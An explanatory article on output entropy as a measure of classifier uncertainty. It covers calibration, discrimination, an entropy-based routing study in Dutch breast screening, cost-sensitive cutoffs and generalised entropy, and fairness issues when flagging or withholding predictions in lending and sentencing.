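# Output entropy as a signal of machine uncertainty in human-AI decisions

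## What output entropy measures and what people can do with it

Output entropy measures the uncertainty in a classifier's prediction for a single case. A classifier is a program that assigns labels to cases, such as naming the animal in a photograph or predicting whether a loan applicant will repay. Most classifiers compute a probability for every available label and predict the label with the highest probability. Output entropy combines these probabilities into one number, which is low when one label has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread over many labels. Researchers have proposed using this number to decide when a person should take over from the machine and when a prediction needs a warning.

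### One photograph, four labels

Suppose a classifier has four labels to choose from: cat, dog, fox and rabbit. For one photograph it gives cat a probability of 0.7 and each of the other animals 0.1. These four numbers, which sum to one, are the label distribution for that photograph. If p stands for the distribution, its entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the labels and a label with zero probability adds nothing. The quantity −log p is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes less likely, so one can read it as the surprise of finding that this label is the true one. Entropy is the average surprise. With base-2 logarithms, cat adds 0.7 × 0.515, or 0.36, and each of the other three labels adds 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.33. The total is 1.36 bits.

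The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, and the natural logarithm gives nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the same photograph has an entropy of 0.94 nats. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. The maximum is the logarithm of the number of labels, which is 1 bit for two labels, 2 bits for four, and 3.32 bits for ten. An entropy of 1 bit therefore means maximum uncertainty between two labels but only moderate uncertainty among ten.

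The formula comes from the theory of telegraph and telephone communication. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, sought a measure of how uncertain we are about which of several events will occur when we know only their probabilities. He required the measure to change continuously with the probabilities and to increase with the number of events when all are equally likely. He also required the total to stay the same when one choice is split into two successive choices, with the second weighted by the probability that it arises. For example, a choice among three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has an entropy of 1.46 bits. One can make the same choice by tossing a fair coin (1 bit) and then, half of the time, choosing again with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 (0.92 bits). The total is 1 plus half of 0.92, which is again 1.46 bits. Shannon proved that only −Σ p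 log p meets all three requirements, apart from a constant factor that sets the unit. He put little weight on the proof and thought the definition's real justification lay in its consequences.

One of those consequences is that entropy can be read as an effective number of options. Shannon showed that a long message of N symbols, with an entropy of H bits per symbol, can for most purposes be treated as one of 2^(HN) equally likely messages, which amounts to a choice among 2^H options per symbol. For a label distribution, 2^H is the effective number of labels. The cat photograph has 2^1.36, or about 2.6, so the classifier's output is as uncertain as a choice among 2.6 equally likely animals. Ecologists measure species diversity in the same way. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains the effective number as the number of types in an imaginary collection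 that is equally diverse but perfectly balanced. This measure belongs to a family that the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), which sets out the mathematics of that family, warns against attaching too much importance to a single number.

### Entropy and the top probability can disagree

If the classifier gives another photograph a probability of 0.5 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0 for fox and rabbit, the entropy is 1 bit. By that measure, there is less uncertainty about this photograph than about the cat photograph, which has an entropy of 1.36 bits. Yet if the probabilities are right, the prediction for this photograph is wrong half of the time, compared with only 30% of the time for the cat photograph.

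| Label distribution | Entropy (bits) | Effective labels | Top probability | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.36 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The two measures can rank the photographs differently because entropy depends on how the probability spreads over all the labels, while the chance of error depends only on the top label's probability. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives both from one principle, that each penalty for forecasts has a matching measure of uncertainty, which is the expected penalty even when the forecast probabilities are exactly right. If the penalty is −log of the probability given to the true label (log loss), the expected penalty is entropy. If the penalty is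 one point for a wrong prediction and none for a right one, the expected penalty is 1 minus the top probability. A third common penalty, the Brier score, squares the gaps between forecast and outcome and leads to 1 − Σ p². This is 0.48 for the cat photograph and 0.50 for the cat-or-dog photograph, so it ranks the cat-or-dog photograph as slightly more uncertain, as the top probability does.

The choice of measure should therefore depend on what the system is for. If a system may decline some cases and the aim is to make few errors on the rest, it should decline those with the lowest top probability. This is Chow's rule, which Chow was the first to prove, according to *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024). *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that the rule requires the model's probabilities to be the true ones. Hofman and colleagues also tested on real data whether the measure should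 match the task. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on a standard dataset, CoverType, and removed the most uncertain cases step by step. The measure that matched the penalty did best each time, and the differences were most noticeable when the penalty was the number of errors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in which the doubt usually concerns only a few labels, the choice of measure could make very little difference. In general, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), one measure suits a task better than another if using it leads to a lower expected loss on that task.

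Even so, entropy remains widely used. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which compares six uncertainty measures, gives the usual reason, which is that entropy reflects how peaked a distribution is, and a flat distribution means complete uncertainty. In some tasks, the spread is also what matters. A doctor looking for the right diagnosis has more left to rule out with four candidates than with two, even if one of the four is the clear favourite.

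With only two labels, entropy and top probability always rank cases in the same order of uncertainty. If the top label has probability p, the other has 1 − p, and entropy falls as p rises from 0.5 to 1. It is 1 bit at 0.5, 0.97 at 0.6, 0.72 at 0.8, 0.47 at 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.99. Any entropy threshold is therefore equivalent to a probability threshold. The scale can still mislead, because a prediction at 80% sounds fairly sure but has 72% of the maximum entropy.

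### Calibration and discrimination

None of these figures shows whether the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Confidence is the probability the model gives to its predicted label, or the figure the system reports for that probability. It is calibrated when it matches observed frequencies. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a system that looks for disease in retinal scans. Half of the scans it gives a 50% chance of disease should turn out to show disease, as should eight in ten of those it gives an 80% chance. Calibrated confidence is useful even when the predicted label stays the same. A doctor would probably treat a patient with a 30% chance of disease differently from one with a 0.1% chance, although the classifier would label both healthy.

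Models are trained to give accurate answers, as Rudner and Toner explain, and this does not guarantee calibration. A classifier also has no way to express "none of the above". If an insect is squashed across a handwritten postal code, the program that reads the digits must still divide a total probability of one among the ten digits, and it may give most of that to a single digit. The entropy would then be low even though the image contains no legible digit. The entropy of a single label distribution also cannot separate doubt that comes from variability in the outcome itself (aleatoric uncertainty) from doubt that better data could reduce (epistemic uncertainty).

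A perfectly calibrated signal can still be useless. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a model gives every patient a 10% chance of having it, the model predicts "healthy" each time with 90% confidence and is right 900 times, as its confidence implies. But every patient gets the same entropy, 0.47 bits, so nothing in the output distinguishes the 100 wrong predictions from the 900 right ones. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) point out more generally that a model that only repeats the overall frequency of each outcome is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful predictions.

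This model lacks discrimination, the ability of a signal to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model gives three right answers, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The model that gave every patient a 10% chance scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, caution that this differs from the AUROC that machine-learning papers usually report, which measures how well a model separates positive from negative cases.

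A model can also have the opposite fault. If it states 55% confidence whenever it is right and 52% whenever it is wrong, its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is terrible. According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), poor calibration leads users to misread the confidence score, whereas a score without any discrimination contains no information. Li and Steyvers note that developers can often correct poor calibration after training by rescaling the scores, while improving discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training. Rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order cannot change the AUROC.

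### From a good signal to a good joint decision

Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the model. It is appropriate when the person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. If a model is right on 80 cases out of 100, someone who always follows it accepts 20 errors, and someone who always ignores it rejects 80 correct answers. The model's overall accuracy does not identify which 20 cases are wrong, but a signal with good discrimination can help to find them.

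A model whose confidence tracks its accuracy can help a person more than a more accurate model whose confidence never varies. Suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time on every kind of case. One model is right 80% of the time, but its confidence never varies, so the person can do no better than always follow it and be right 80% of the time. Another model is right only 75% of the time, but its accuracy is 95% on the half of cases where its confidence is high and 55% on the half where its confidence is low. If the person follows this model when its confidence is high and decides alone when it is low, the joint accuracy is the average of 95% and 70%, or 82.5%.

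The combination also outperforms both the person (70%) and that model (75%). Researchers call it complementarity when a human and an AI together do better than either does alone, though some studies use a stricter comparison.

Li and Steyvers worked out the general conditions for such reversals. In their mathematical model, the person follows the AI whenever its chance of being right, given its stated confidence, is at least as high as the person's own. Joint accuracy then depends on the person's confidence, the AI's accuracy and the AI's discrimination. Reversals do not occur when the person has almost nothing to contribute, because the best policy is then to accept every recommendation and only the AI's accuracy matters. They tested the theory on 110 people recruited online, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and used an AI's prediction and confidence score to help them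 judge which colour was most common. Better discrimination improved people's decisions, and reversals did occur. However, the theory assumes that people know their own chance of being right, and nobody had expert knowledge relevant to the task.

### Five uses of the signal

People can put output entropy, or a closely related signal, to work in five ways.

- Route: the signal determines who handles a case. The machine may settle the low-entropy cases and leave the others to people.
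- Withhold: a person decides every case, but the system hides its prediction when entropy passes a threshold. This is abstention.
- Flag: the person always sees the prediction, with a warning attached when entropy is high.
- Show: the person sees the uncertainty itself, as a probability, a phrase that expresses doubt or a shortlist of possible labels.
- Combine: a formula merges the person's judgment with the model's label distribution.

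Entropy leaves out the prediction, which can be an advantage for routing. Bhatt and colleagues observe that when a system passes a case to a doctor, it may matter only how uncertain the model was, not whether it leaned towards cancer or away from it. Withholding and flagging can use the same threshold and still give the person very different information. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) call the flag "selective friction" in *Unequal Uncertainty*. They point out that withholding assumes people judge uncertain cases better without the AI than with it, and they consider this often unwarranted.

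The unsolved problem is how to turn a correct measurement of the model's uncertainty into a good decision. Entropy describes the model's state, but a good decision also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, what the person knows and how they react to the signal.

Entropy does not account for how harmful each kind of error would be. Predictions of a 5% and a 95% chance of cancer have the same entropy, 0.29 bits, although a missed cancer and a false alarm have very different consequences.

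Handing cases to a person can lower accuracy if the person knows too little about them. In the calculation above, the person was right on 70% of the cases that were hard for the model. If those cases are hard for people too, and the person decides them alone and gets only half right, joint accuracy falls to 72.5%. That is below the 75% that the model achieves by itself, even though its confidence signal is as good as before.

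People's reactions to uncertainty information are the hardest part to predict. Sargeant and colleagues stress that a warning conveys the model's own uncertainty, not whether the prediction is correct, so a person who treats a flag as proof of error will reject good advice. Some people also have trouble comparing percentages. Bhatt and colleagues cite a survey in which 20% of German and American participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk of getting a disease. Verbal descriptions can be misread too. Readers of a climate report took "very likely" to mean a probability of around 60%, when the intended meaning was more than 90%.

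## Breast screening: entropy decides which mammograms radiologists read

Routing is easier for people than the other uses of entropy because nobody has to interpret the number. Breast screening is an obvious place to try it because most women who attend do not have cancer, yet many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, this double reading finds more cancers but doubles the workload. Experienced readers are also becoming scarce.

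In August 2025, Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands published *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* in the journal *Radiology*. They tested whether a model could decide some examinations alone and route the rest to radiologists, without changing how many cancers the programme finds or how many women it recalls for further tests. According to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which owns the journal, the team used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, made in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. The examinations included 332 cancers found by screening and 34 interval cancers, which came to light between screening rounds. Radiologists had read all the mammograms years earlier, so the team could calculate what would have happened if the model had decided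 some of them.

### How the rule sorts examinations

The trade summary *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* describes how the model works. The model first marks suspicious regions in the mammogram. A neural network then estimates how likely each region is to be malignant, and the model combines these estimates into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole examination. A separate number expresses how uncertain the network is about the regions.

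The team compared eight ways of calculating that uncertainty. Some used only the network's probability, and others used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off to see how the answers vary. Each calculation covered either the most suspicious region or all of them. The best measure was the entropy of the mean probability of malignancy for the most suspicious region. An earlier study by the same group, *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024), compared the entropy of the average output with the variance across repeated runs on 6,477 suspicious regions. The network found 92.1% of the malignant regions overall. Among the half of regions it was most certain about, it found 97.1% when certainty was measured by entropy and 96.9% when it was measured by variance, so entropy had only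 a negligible advantage.

The 2025 rule needs two thresholds, one for entropy and one for the examination score:

- If entropy is above its threshold, two radiologists read the examination, whatever its score.
- If entropy is below its threshold and the score is low, the model clears the woman and no radiologist looks at the images.
- If entropy is below its threshold and the score is high, the model recalls the woman, again without a radiologist.

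The researchers divided the women into two equal groups. In the first, they looked for the pair of thresholds that sent the fewest examinations to radiologists while finding at least as many cancers as double reading and recalling no more women. They then applied those thresholds to the second group. With three of the eight uncertainty measures, the model could take over some examinations and still meet both conditions.

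### Results

| Strategy | Share that radiologists read | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Entropy routing | 61.9% | 23.6 | 6.6 |
| Examination score only: model clears the lowest scores | 91.1% | similar to double reading | similar to double reading |
| Model alone | 0% | 52.8 | similar to double reading |

With entropy routing, the model decided 38.1% of examinations, and the numbers of recalls and detected cancers barely changed. When the same model decided every examination, it took more than twice as many recalls to find about as many cancers.

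The differences between entropy routing and double reading were not statistically significant, but they may not be zero. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* gives 95% confidence intervals for entropy routing of 21.6 to 25.5 recalls and 5.5 to 7.7 cancers per 1,000, but misprints all of these rates as percentages. The test group had about 20,700 examinations, so a difference of 0.1 cancers per 1,000 is roughly two cancers.

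The model cleared nearly all the examinations it decided, about 376 of the 381 in every 1,000. It alone would have recalled about 4.5 women per 1,000 examined, or 19% of the women recalled.

The model was more reliable on examinations classed as certain by their entropy, with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for uncertain ones. This AUC measures how well the model's score separates women with cancer from women without it, not how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. Some gap is expected, because an entropy threshold removes the middling scores from the certain group and leaves extreme scores that are easier to tell apart.

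To compare the model with radiologists, the team set it to match their false-alarm rate in each group. On certain examinations, the model found 85.4% of cancers and the radiologists found 88.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. That group contained only about 80 cancers, so the difference amounts to about three. On uncertain examinations, the model found fewer cancers than the radiologists did. In *When AI Knows Its Limits*, an editorial published with the study, Baltzer (2025) called the model's output on the certain cases "consistently accurate". That seems generous, because the model missed about one in seven cancers in that group at this setting.

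The radiologists had an advantage on examinations where the model was uncertain, but Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that they also made more mistakes on these examinations than on others. The model was more likely to be uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so the rule would not spread the radiologists' attention evenly.

The entropy threshold would have sent radiologists two invasive cancers that the model scored too low to recall. The women were 63 and 67, with examination scores of 44 and 40 and entropies of 0.98 and 0.86, and radiologists had in fact recalled both. The rule would have missed one cancer that screening had found, in a 52-year-old woman with a score of 30 and an entropy of 0.57, which counted as certain. Radiologists had also found her case hard. The first saw nothing suspicious, the second did, and a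 further reading led to recall. She had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts.

### What a simulation cannot show

All these results assume that radiologists would read the uncertain examinations on their own exactly as they did when easy ones were mixed in. In *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, call this the assumption of consistent behaviour and doubt that it holds. They studied systems that only clear women. When such a system removes healthy women, cancer becomes more common among the rest, so the researchers expect radiologists to change how readily they recall women.

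The Dutch rule, by contrast, would leave radiologists with harder examinations, because the model would take away both the clear cancers and the clearly healthy women. For the same reason, cancer was about as common in the uncertain examinations (8.6 per 1,000) as in the certain ones (9.8 per 1,000). The recorded readings cannot show whether radiologists would become more careful or more tired, or simply recall more women.

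The study did not measure reading time either. If uncertain examinations take longer to read, radiologists who read 38.1% fewer examinations would save less than 38.1% of their reading time. All the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. The uncertainty measure also did not account for the chance that the first stage had failed to mark a suspicious region. In an interview with the medical outlet AJMC (2025), Verboom doubted that the numbers would apply directly to other countries. In the United States, for instance, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

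When the study appeared, Dutch screening was not using AI, and the team was planning a prospective study that would follow new patients. According to Radboudumc's *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists*, Sweden has taken a more cautious route, in which AI replaces the second radiologist and a human second reader steps in only if the AI is uncertain. One radiologist therefore still sees every mammogram. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (2025) applied a similar idea to prostate scans, again as a simulation. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested the reverse arrangement, in which the AI decided the cases that the radiologist had marked as uncertain.

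### Why costs call for two separate cutoffs

Even if the simulation represents radiologists accurately, entropy alone cannot determine which mammograms they should read. With only two outcomes, cancer or no cancer, an entropy threshold is equivalent to two probability cutoffs at equal distances from 0.5. A missed cancer and a false alarm have very different consequences, so the best cutoffs usually lie at very different distances from 0.5.

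Suppose a missed cancer carries a loss of 100, a needless recall a loss of 5 and a human reading a loss of 1. Assume for now that the human reading is perfect. If p is the probability of cancer, clearing the woman has an average loss of 100p. Recalling her has an average loss of 5(1 − p), because the recall is needless only if she is healthy. A human should read the mammogram when both losses are greater than 1, which is when p is between 0.01 and 0.80.

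| Probability of cancer | Entropy (bits) | Cost of clearing | Cost of recalling | Cost of human reading | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Clear |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 10 | 4.5 | 1 | Human reads |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 50 | 2.5 | 1 | Human reads |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Recall |
| 0.995 | 0.05 | 99.5 | 0.03 | 1 | Recall |

The examinations at 0.10 and 0.90 have the same entropy, but a human should read only the first. Entropy is 0.08 bits at the lower cutoff of 0.01 and 0.72 bits at the upper cutoff of 0.80, so no single threshold fits both. A threshold of 0.08 bits sends everything between 0.01 and 0.99 to the human, including women above 0.80, who should go straight to further tests. A threshold of 0.72 bits sends only the cases between 0.20 and 0.80, and leaves the machine to decide about women with a 10% chance of cancer. Even if the machine makes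 the better choice and recalls them, the average loss is 4.5, compared with 1 for a human reading.

If M is the cost of a missed cancer, R the cost of a needless recall and h the cost of a human reading, the cutoffs are h/M and 1 − h/R. They are symmetric around 0.5 only when M and R are equal.

The best cutoffs also depend on how accurate the radiologists are. If they miss one cancer in ten and their decision is final, a human reading costs 1 + 10p on average, and they should read only cases with p between about 0.011 and 0.27. A mammogram at p = 0.5, where entropy is highest, is above both cutoffs. It should go straight to recall, because a recall costs 2.5 on average and a human reading costs 6.

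Real screening is more lopsided than this example. Fan and colleagues infer the relative weight of the two errors from radiologists' own behaviour, assuming that experienced readers already balance them correctly. For the United States, they use an earlier estimate that a missed cancer is as bad as 162 needless recalls, and for European double reading they arrive at 111. With a ratio of 162, clearing and recalling are equally good choices when the chance of cancer is 1 in 163, or about 0.6%. Entropy at that point is only 0.05 bits, so a system that treats low entropy as safe would not refer these mammograms to a radiologist, even though they are the most finely balanced decisions.

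These ratios can also change whether a system counts as an improvement. Fan and colleagues applied the European figure to a Norwegian simulation with 122,969 mammograms. When the AI cleared the 70% of examinations it rated least suspicious, recalls fell from 32 to 12 per 1,000, and cancers found fell from 6.1 to 5.3. The 0.8 lost cancers weigh as much as 89 needless recalls, far more than the 19 or so that the system avoided. The calculation leaves out the radiologists' saved time, which Fan and colleagues think might make up for small losses. By the same ratio, the 0.3 fewer recalls per 1,000 in the Dutch study carry very little weight, and a loss of even 0.01 cancers per 1,000 would outweigh them. The case for entropy routing therefore depends on the number of cancers found, which the Dutch study could measure only roughly.

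### Chow's rule and generalised entropy

Entropy routing is exactly right in one special case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the 1970 version of Chow's rule, which assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer, and c to declining to answer, where c is less than 0.5. The classifier should therefore decline when its top probability is 1 − c or less. With two labels, this means declining when the probability of either label is between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.8, and an entropy threshold of 0.72 bits gives the same decisions. This equivalence requires both kinds of error to have the same penalty.

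Charoenphakdee and colleagues also point out that the rule does not need exact probabilities. If c is 0.2, the classifier answers regardless of whether the chance of a label is 88% or 96%. They therefore replace the hard task of estimating exact probabilities with easier tasks, each of which is to determine which side of a cutoff a case falls on. In the screening example, the model would have to determine whether the risk exceeds 1% and whether it exceeds 80%. Mistaking a risk of 0.5% for 1.5% would change the decision, but mistaking 40% for 60% would not.

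Errors in probability estimates are a second reason to use separate cutoffs. Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class when the estimates contain errors. Setting such thresholds by cost is often difficult because people usually do not know the costs, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). That paper instead limits the share of cases the classifier may reject. The Dutch team did not state costs either, and required the rule to match the detection and recall rates of double reading.

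A broader definition of entropy brings the costs back in. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, argued that if the possible actions and their losses are known, the measure of uncertainty should presumably follow from them. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, define the generalised entropy of a distribution P as

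H(P) = min over actions a of L(P, a)

where L(P, a) is the average loss from action a when outcomes follow P. Generalised entropy is thus the loss that remains after making the best available choice. (When no action quite reaches the minimum, the definition uses the limit that the losses approach.)

Shannon entropy is the special case in which the action is to state a probability and the loss is log loss. Suppose the true chance of cancer is 20%. A forecaster who states 20% has an average loss of 0.72 bits, which is the Shannon entropy. Stating 10% raises the average to 0.79 bits, and stating 50% raises it to 1 bit. Stating the true probability gives the lowest average loss. Grünwald and Dawid mention data compression and a form of gambling as problems in which log loss is clearly appropriate. A screening programme instead has to decide whether to clear or recall each woman.

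With the costs from the example, the generalised entropy of a screening decision made without a human is the smaller of 100p and 5(1 − p). It peaks at a probability of about 0.048, where clearing and recalling both have an expected cost of 4.76, and falls to 2.5 at a probability of 0.5. By this measure, a woman with a 5% chance of cancer is a harder decision for the machine than a woman with a 50% chance. The human should read the mammogram whenever generalised entropy exceeds 1, the cost of a reading. This single threshold gives exactly the cutoffs of 0.01 and 0.80. Chow's rule has the same form, with 1 minus the top probability as the entropy and c as the cost of a reading.

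DeGroot's theory also gives a value for the radiologist's reading. He defined the information in an experiment as the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty, and a reading can be treated as an experiment. A perfect reading removes all of the expected loss, so it is worth buying whenever that loss is greater than its price. An imperfect reading leaves some expected loss, which *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) calls generalised conditional entropy. In this theory, information never increases the expected loss, because the decision-maker can ignore it. The imperfect radiologist did harm at p = 0.5 only because the rule made the radiologist's decision final. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious, the chance of cancer would still be 9%, so the programme should recall the woman.

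### How far the objection applies to the Dutch study

The Dutch rule is more complicated than two cutoffs on one probability, because its entropy and its examination score come from different calculations. The published cases make this visible. If a score of 30 were simply a 30% probability, its entropy would be 0.88 bits, but the woman with that score had an entropy of 0.57. That value corresponds to a probability of about 0.13 or 0.87. (The values seem to be in bits, since two-label entropy in nats cannot exceed 0.69.)

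The network's probabilities also cannot be the women's actual risks. An entropy of 0.57 counted as certain and 0.86 as uncertain, so the threshold lies between them. Every uncertain examination therefore had an entropy above 0.57, which requires a regional probability above 0.13. If these probabilities were calibrated, cancer would be present in at least 8% of all examinations, because 61.9% counted as uncertain. The actual rate was about 0.9%.

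This weakens the objection that entropy treats both kinds of error as equally harmful. Cutoffs that are symmetric on the network's scale may be far from symmetric in real risk, and the team adjusted its thresholds to real outcomes. But a single entropy threshold sets both cutoffs, so if the programme wanted stronger evidence before clearing a woman, it would also have to require stronger evidence before letting the model recall one.

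The benefit of entropy itself is harder to establish. Verboom said in the press release that the malignancy score is not always a good guide to certainty, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. But with two labels, entropy is calculated from a single probability, so any overconfidence in that probability also affects the entropy. Any benefit from the uncertainty measure must therefore come from using the most suspicious region or from averaging, not from the entropy formula.

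The comparison with the score-only rule does not settle the question, because that rule let the model clear women but never recall them. It left 91.1% of examinations to radiologists. Fan and colleagues explain that the number of cancers found in such a simulation can only stay the same or fall. Entropy routing also let the model recall women, so it could make up for a missed cancer by finding one that the radiologists had overlooked. A fairer comparison would use a rule with two freely chosen cutoffs on the examination score, one for clearing and one for recalling.

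AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography Practical Applications* quotes the researchers' proposal for a less symmetric rule, in which the model would decide alone only when the score is low and the certainty high, and radiologists would read everything else. Most women want at least one radiologist to look at their mammogram, according to Verboom, and this rule would at least guarantee that for every woman the programme recalls. Because the model makes so few recalls on its own, radiologists would read only slightly more examinations, about 62.4% instead of 61.9%.

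## Loans and reoffending: entropy decides whether an official sees a prediction or a warning

Under the Dutch screening rule, the machine decided alone when entropy was low. Sargeant and colleagues, in an analysis for the European Conference on Algorithmic Fairness in September 2026, consider systems in which an official decides every case and entropy only affects what the official sees. When entropy reaches a threshold, the system either withholds its prediction (abstention) or shows it with a yellow flag. They examine both designs under UK law, using the examples of a lender deciding on loans and a judge deciding on sentences. Their analysis is legal and conceptual and includes no experiment, so their claims about how officials react to flags rely on other people's studies.

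In both examples, the model predicts something that has not happened yet. When a model's output for a mammogram is uncertain, a radiologist can look for a tumour that is already there. But a loan officer who takes over an uncertain application can't observe the future any more than the model can, so the usual reason for handing over uncertain cases is weaker.

### Four outcomes for a flagged loan application

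The imagined model predicts either a low or a high risk of default. When the lender sees an uncertain prediction with a flag, four outcomes are possible.

| Uncertain prediction | Lender's decision | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Refuses | The lender may have ignored the flag and passed on the model's bias |
| Low risk | Refuses | The lender may have acted on prejudice, or on distrust of any flagged prediction |
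| Low risk | Grants | The lender may have agreed without thinking, and the applicant may default |
| High risk | Grants | The lender may have spotted a gap in the data, but may also be wrong |

Sargeant and colleagues worry most about the lender who overrides a favourable prediction and refuses the loan. The lender may have relevant information that the model lacks, but the uncertainty flag also gives a prejudiced or overcautious lender a reason to refuse. If these refusals fall mainly on one ethnic group, the flag harms the people it should protect.

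The opposite override, granting a loan despite a high-risk prediction, could help applicants from groups with little credit history in the training data, but Sargeant and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak.

When the system abstains, the lender has no prediction to override. Applicants with uncertain predictions wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. The lender also loses information, because a threshold of 0.8 bits withholds every probability between about 0.24 and 0.76. If the model is calibrated, some of those predictions are right three times out of four.

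### What changes in sentencing

The same four combinations arise when a model predicts reoffending and a judge chooses between a strict and a light sentence. An unjustified strict sentence does far more harm than a refused loan. Unlike in lending, the constitutional norm is for a judge to decide without an algorithm, and any algorithmic help has to be justified against that norm. Abstention restores the norm only for defendants whose predictions are uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues expect women and people from racialised communities to be over-represented among these defendants, because the training data contain fewer cases like theirs.

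In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, if five written warnings accompanied it. Critics objected that judges are poorly placed to evaluate such a tool and tend to anchor on the score once they have seen it. An entropy flag might help a judge tell a doubtful prediction from a firm one, but the Wisconsin warnings cannot, because they accompany every score.

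*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined actual sentencing and found that judges changed their sentences in response to a risk tool but systematically departed from its recommendations. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

### How one threshold can flag a whole group

Suppose a lending model gives every applicant in group A a default probability of either 0.05 or 0.95, and every applicant in group B either 0.3 or 0.7. The entropy is 0.29 bits for everyone in group A and 0.88 bits for everyone in group B. A rule that flags predictions with entropy above 0.8 bits therefore flags everyone in group B and nobody in group A, even though it doesn't use group membership.

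The probabilities may be accurate. Group B may have thinner credit records, so that the model is wrong about 30% of its members and only 5% of group A. The flags then correctly reflect the difference in error rates between the groups, but they can't help an official tell right predictions from wrong ones within group B, because all of them carry the same flag.

In other cases, the flags come from a fault in the model. Sargeant and colleagues assume that the model is calibrated for the whole population but not within each group. Suppose it gives 1,000 applicants a 30% chance of default, and 300 of them do default. Of the 800 applicants in a majority group, 280 default (35%), while only 20 of the 200 in a minority group do (10%). The system flags everyone in the minority group because it puts their risk at 30%, but it would flag none of them at their true rate of 10%, where entropy is only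 0.47 bits.

Unequal effects can also arise because a threshold flags too little. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models on five datasets in which a clue usually matches the right answer but can mislead. One model was used to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube and miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

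Jones and colleagues let the models decline their least confident cases, which with two labels is the same as using an entropy threshold. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others or lost accuracy. When the model answered only half of the cases in a three-label task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In a task about hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model declined more cases.

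Accuracy can fall in this way when a model is confidently wrong about many members of a group. Suppose its predictions are correct for 60 people out of 100 and wrong for 40, and it is confident in 30 of the correct predictions and 30 of the wrong ones. If it makes only the confident predictions, its accuracy drops from 60% to 50%.

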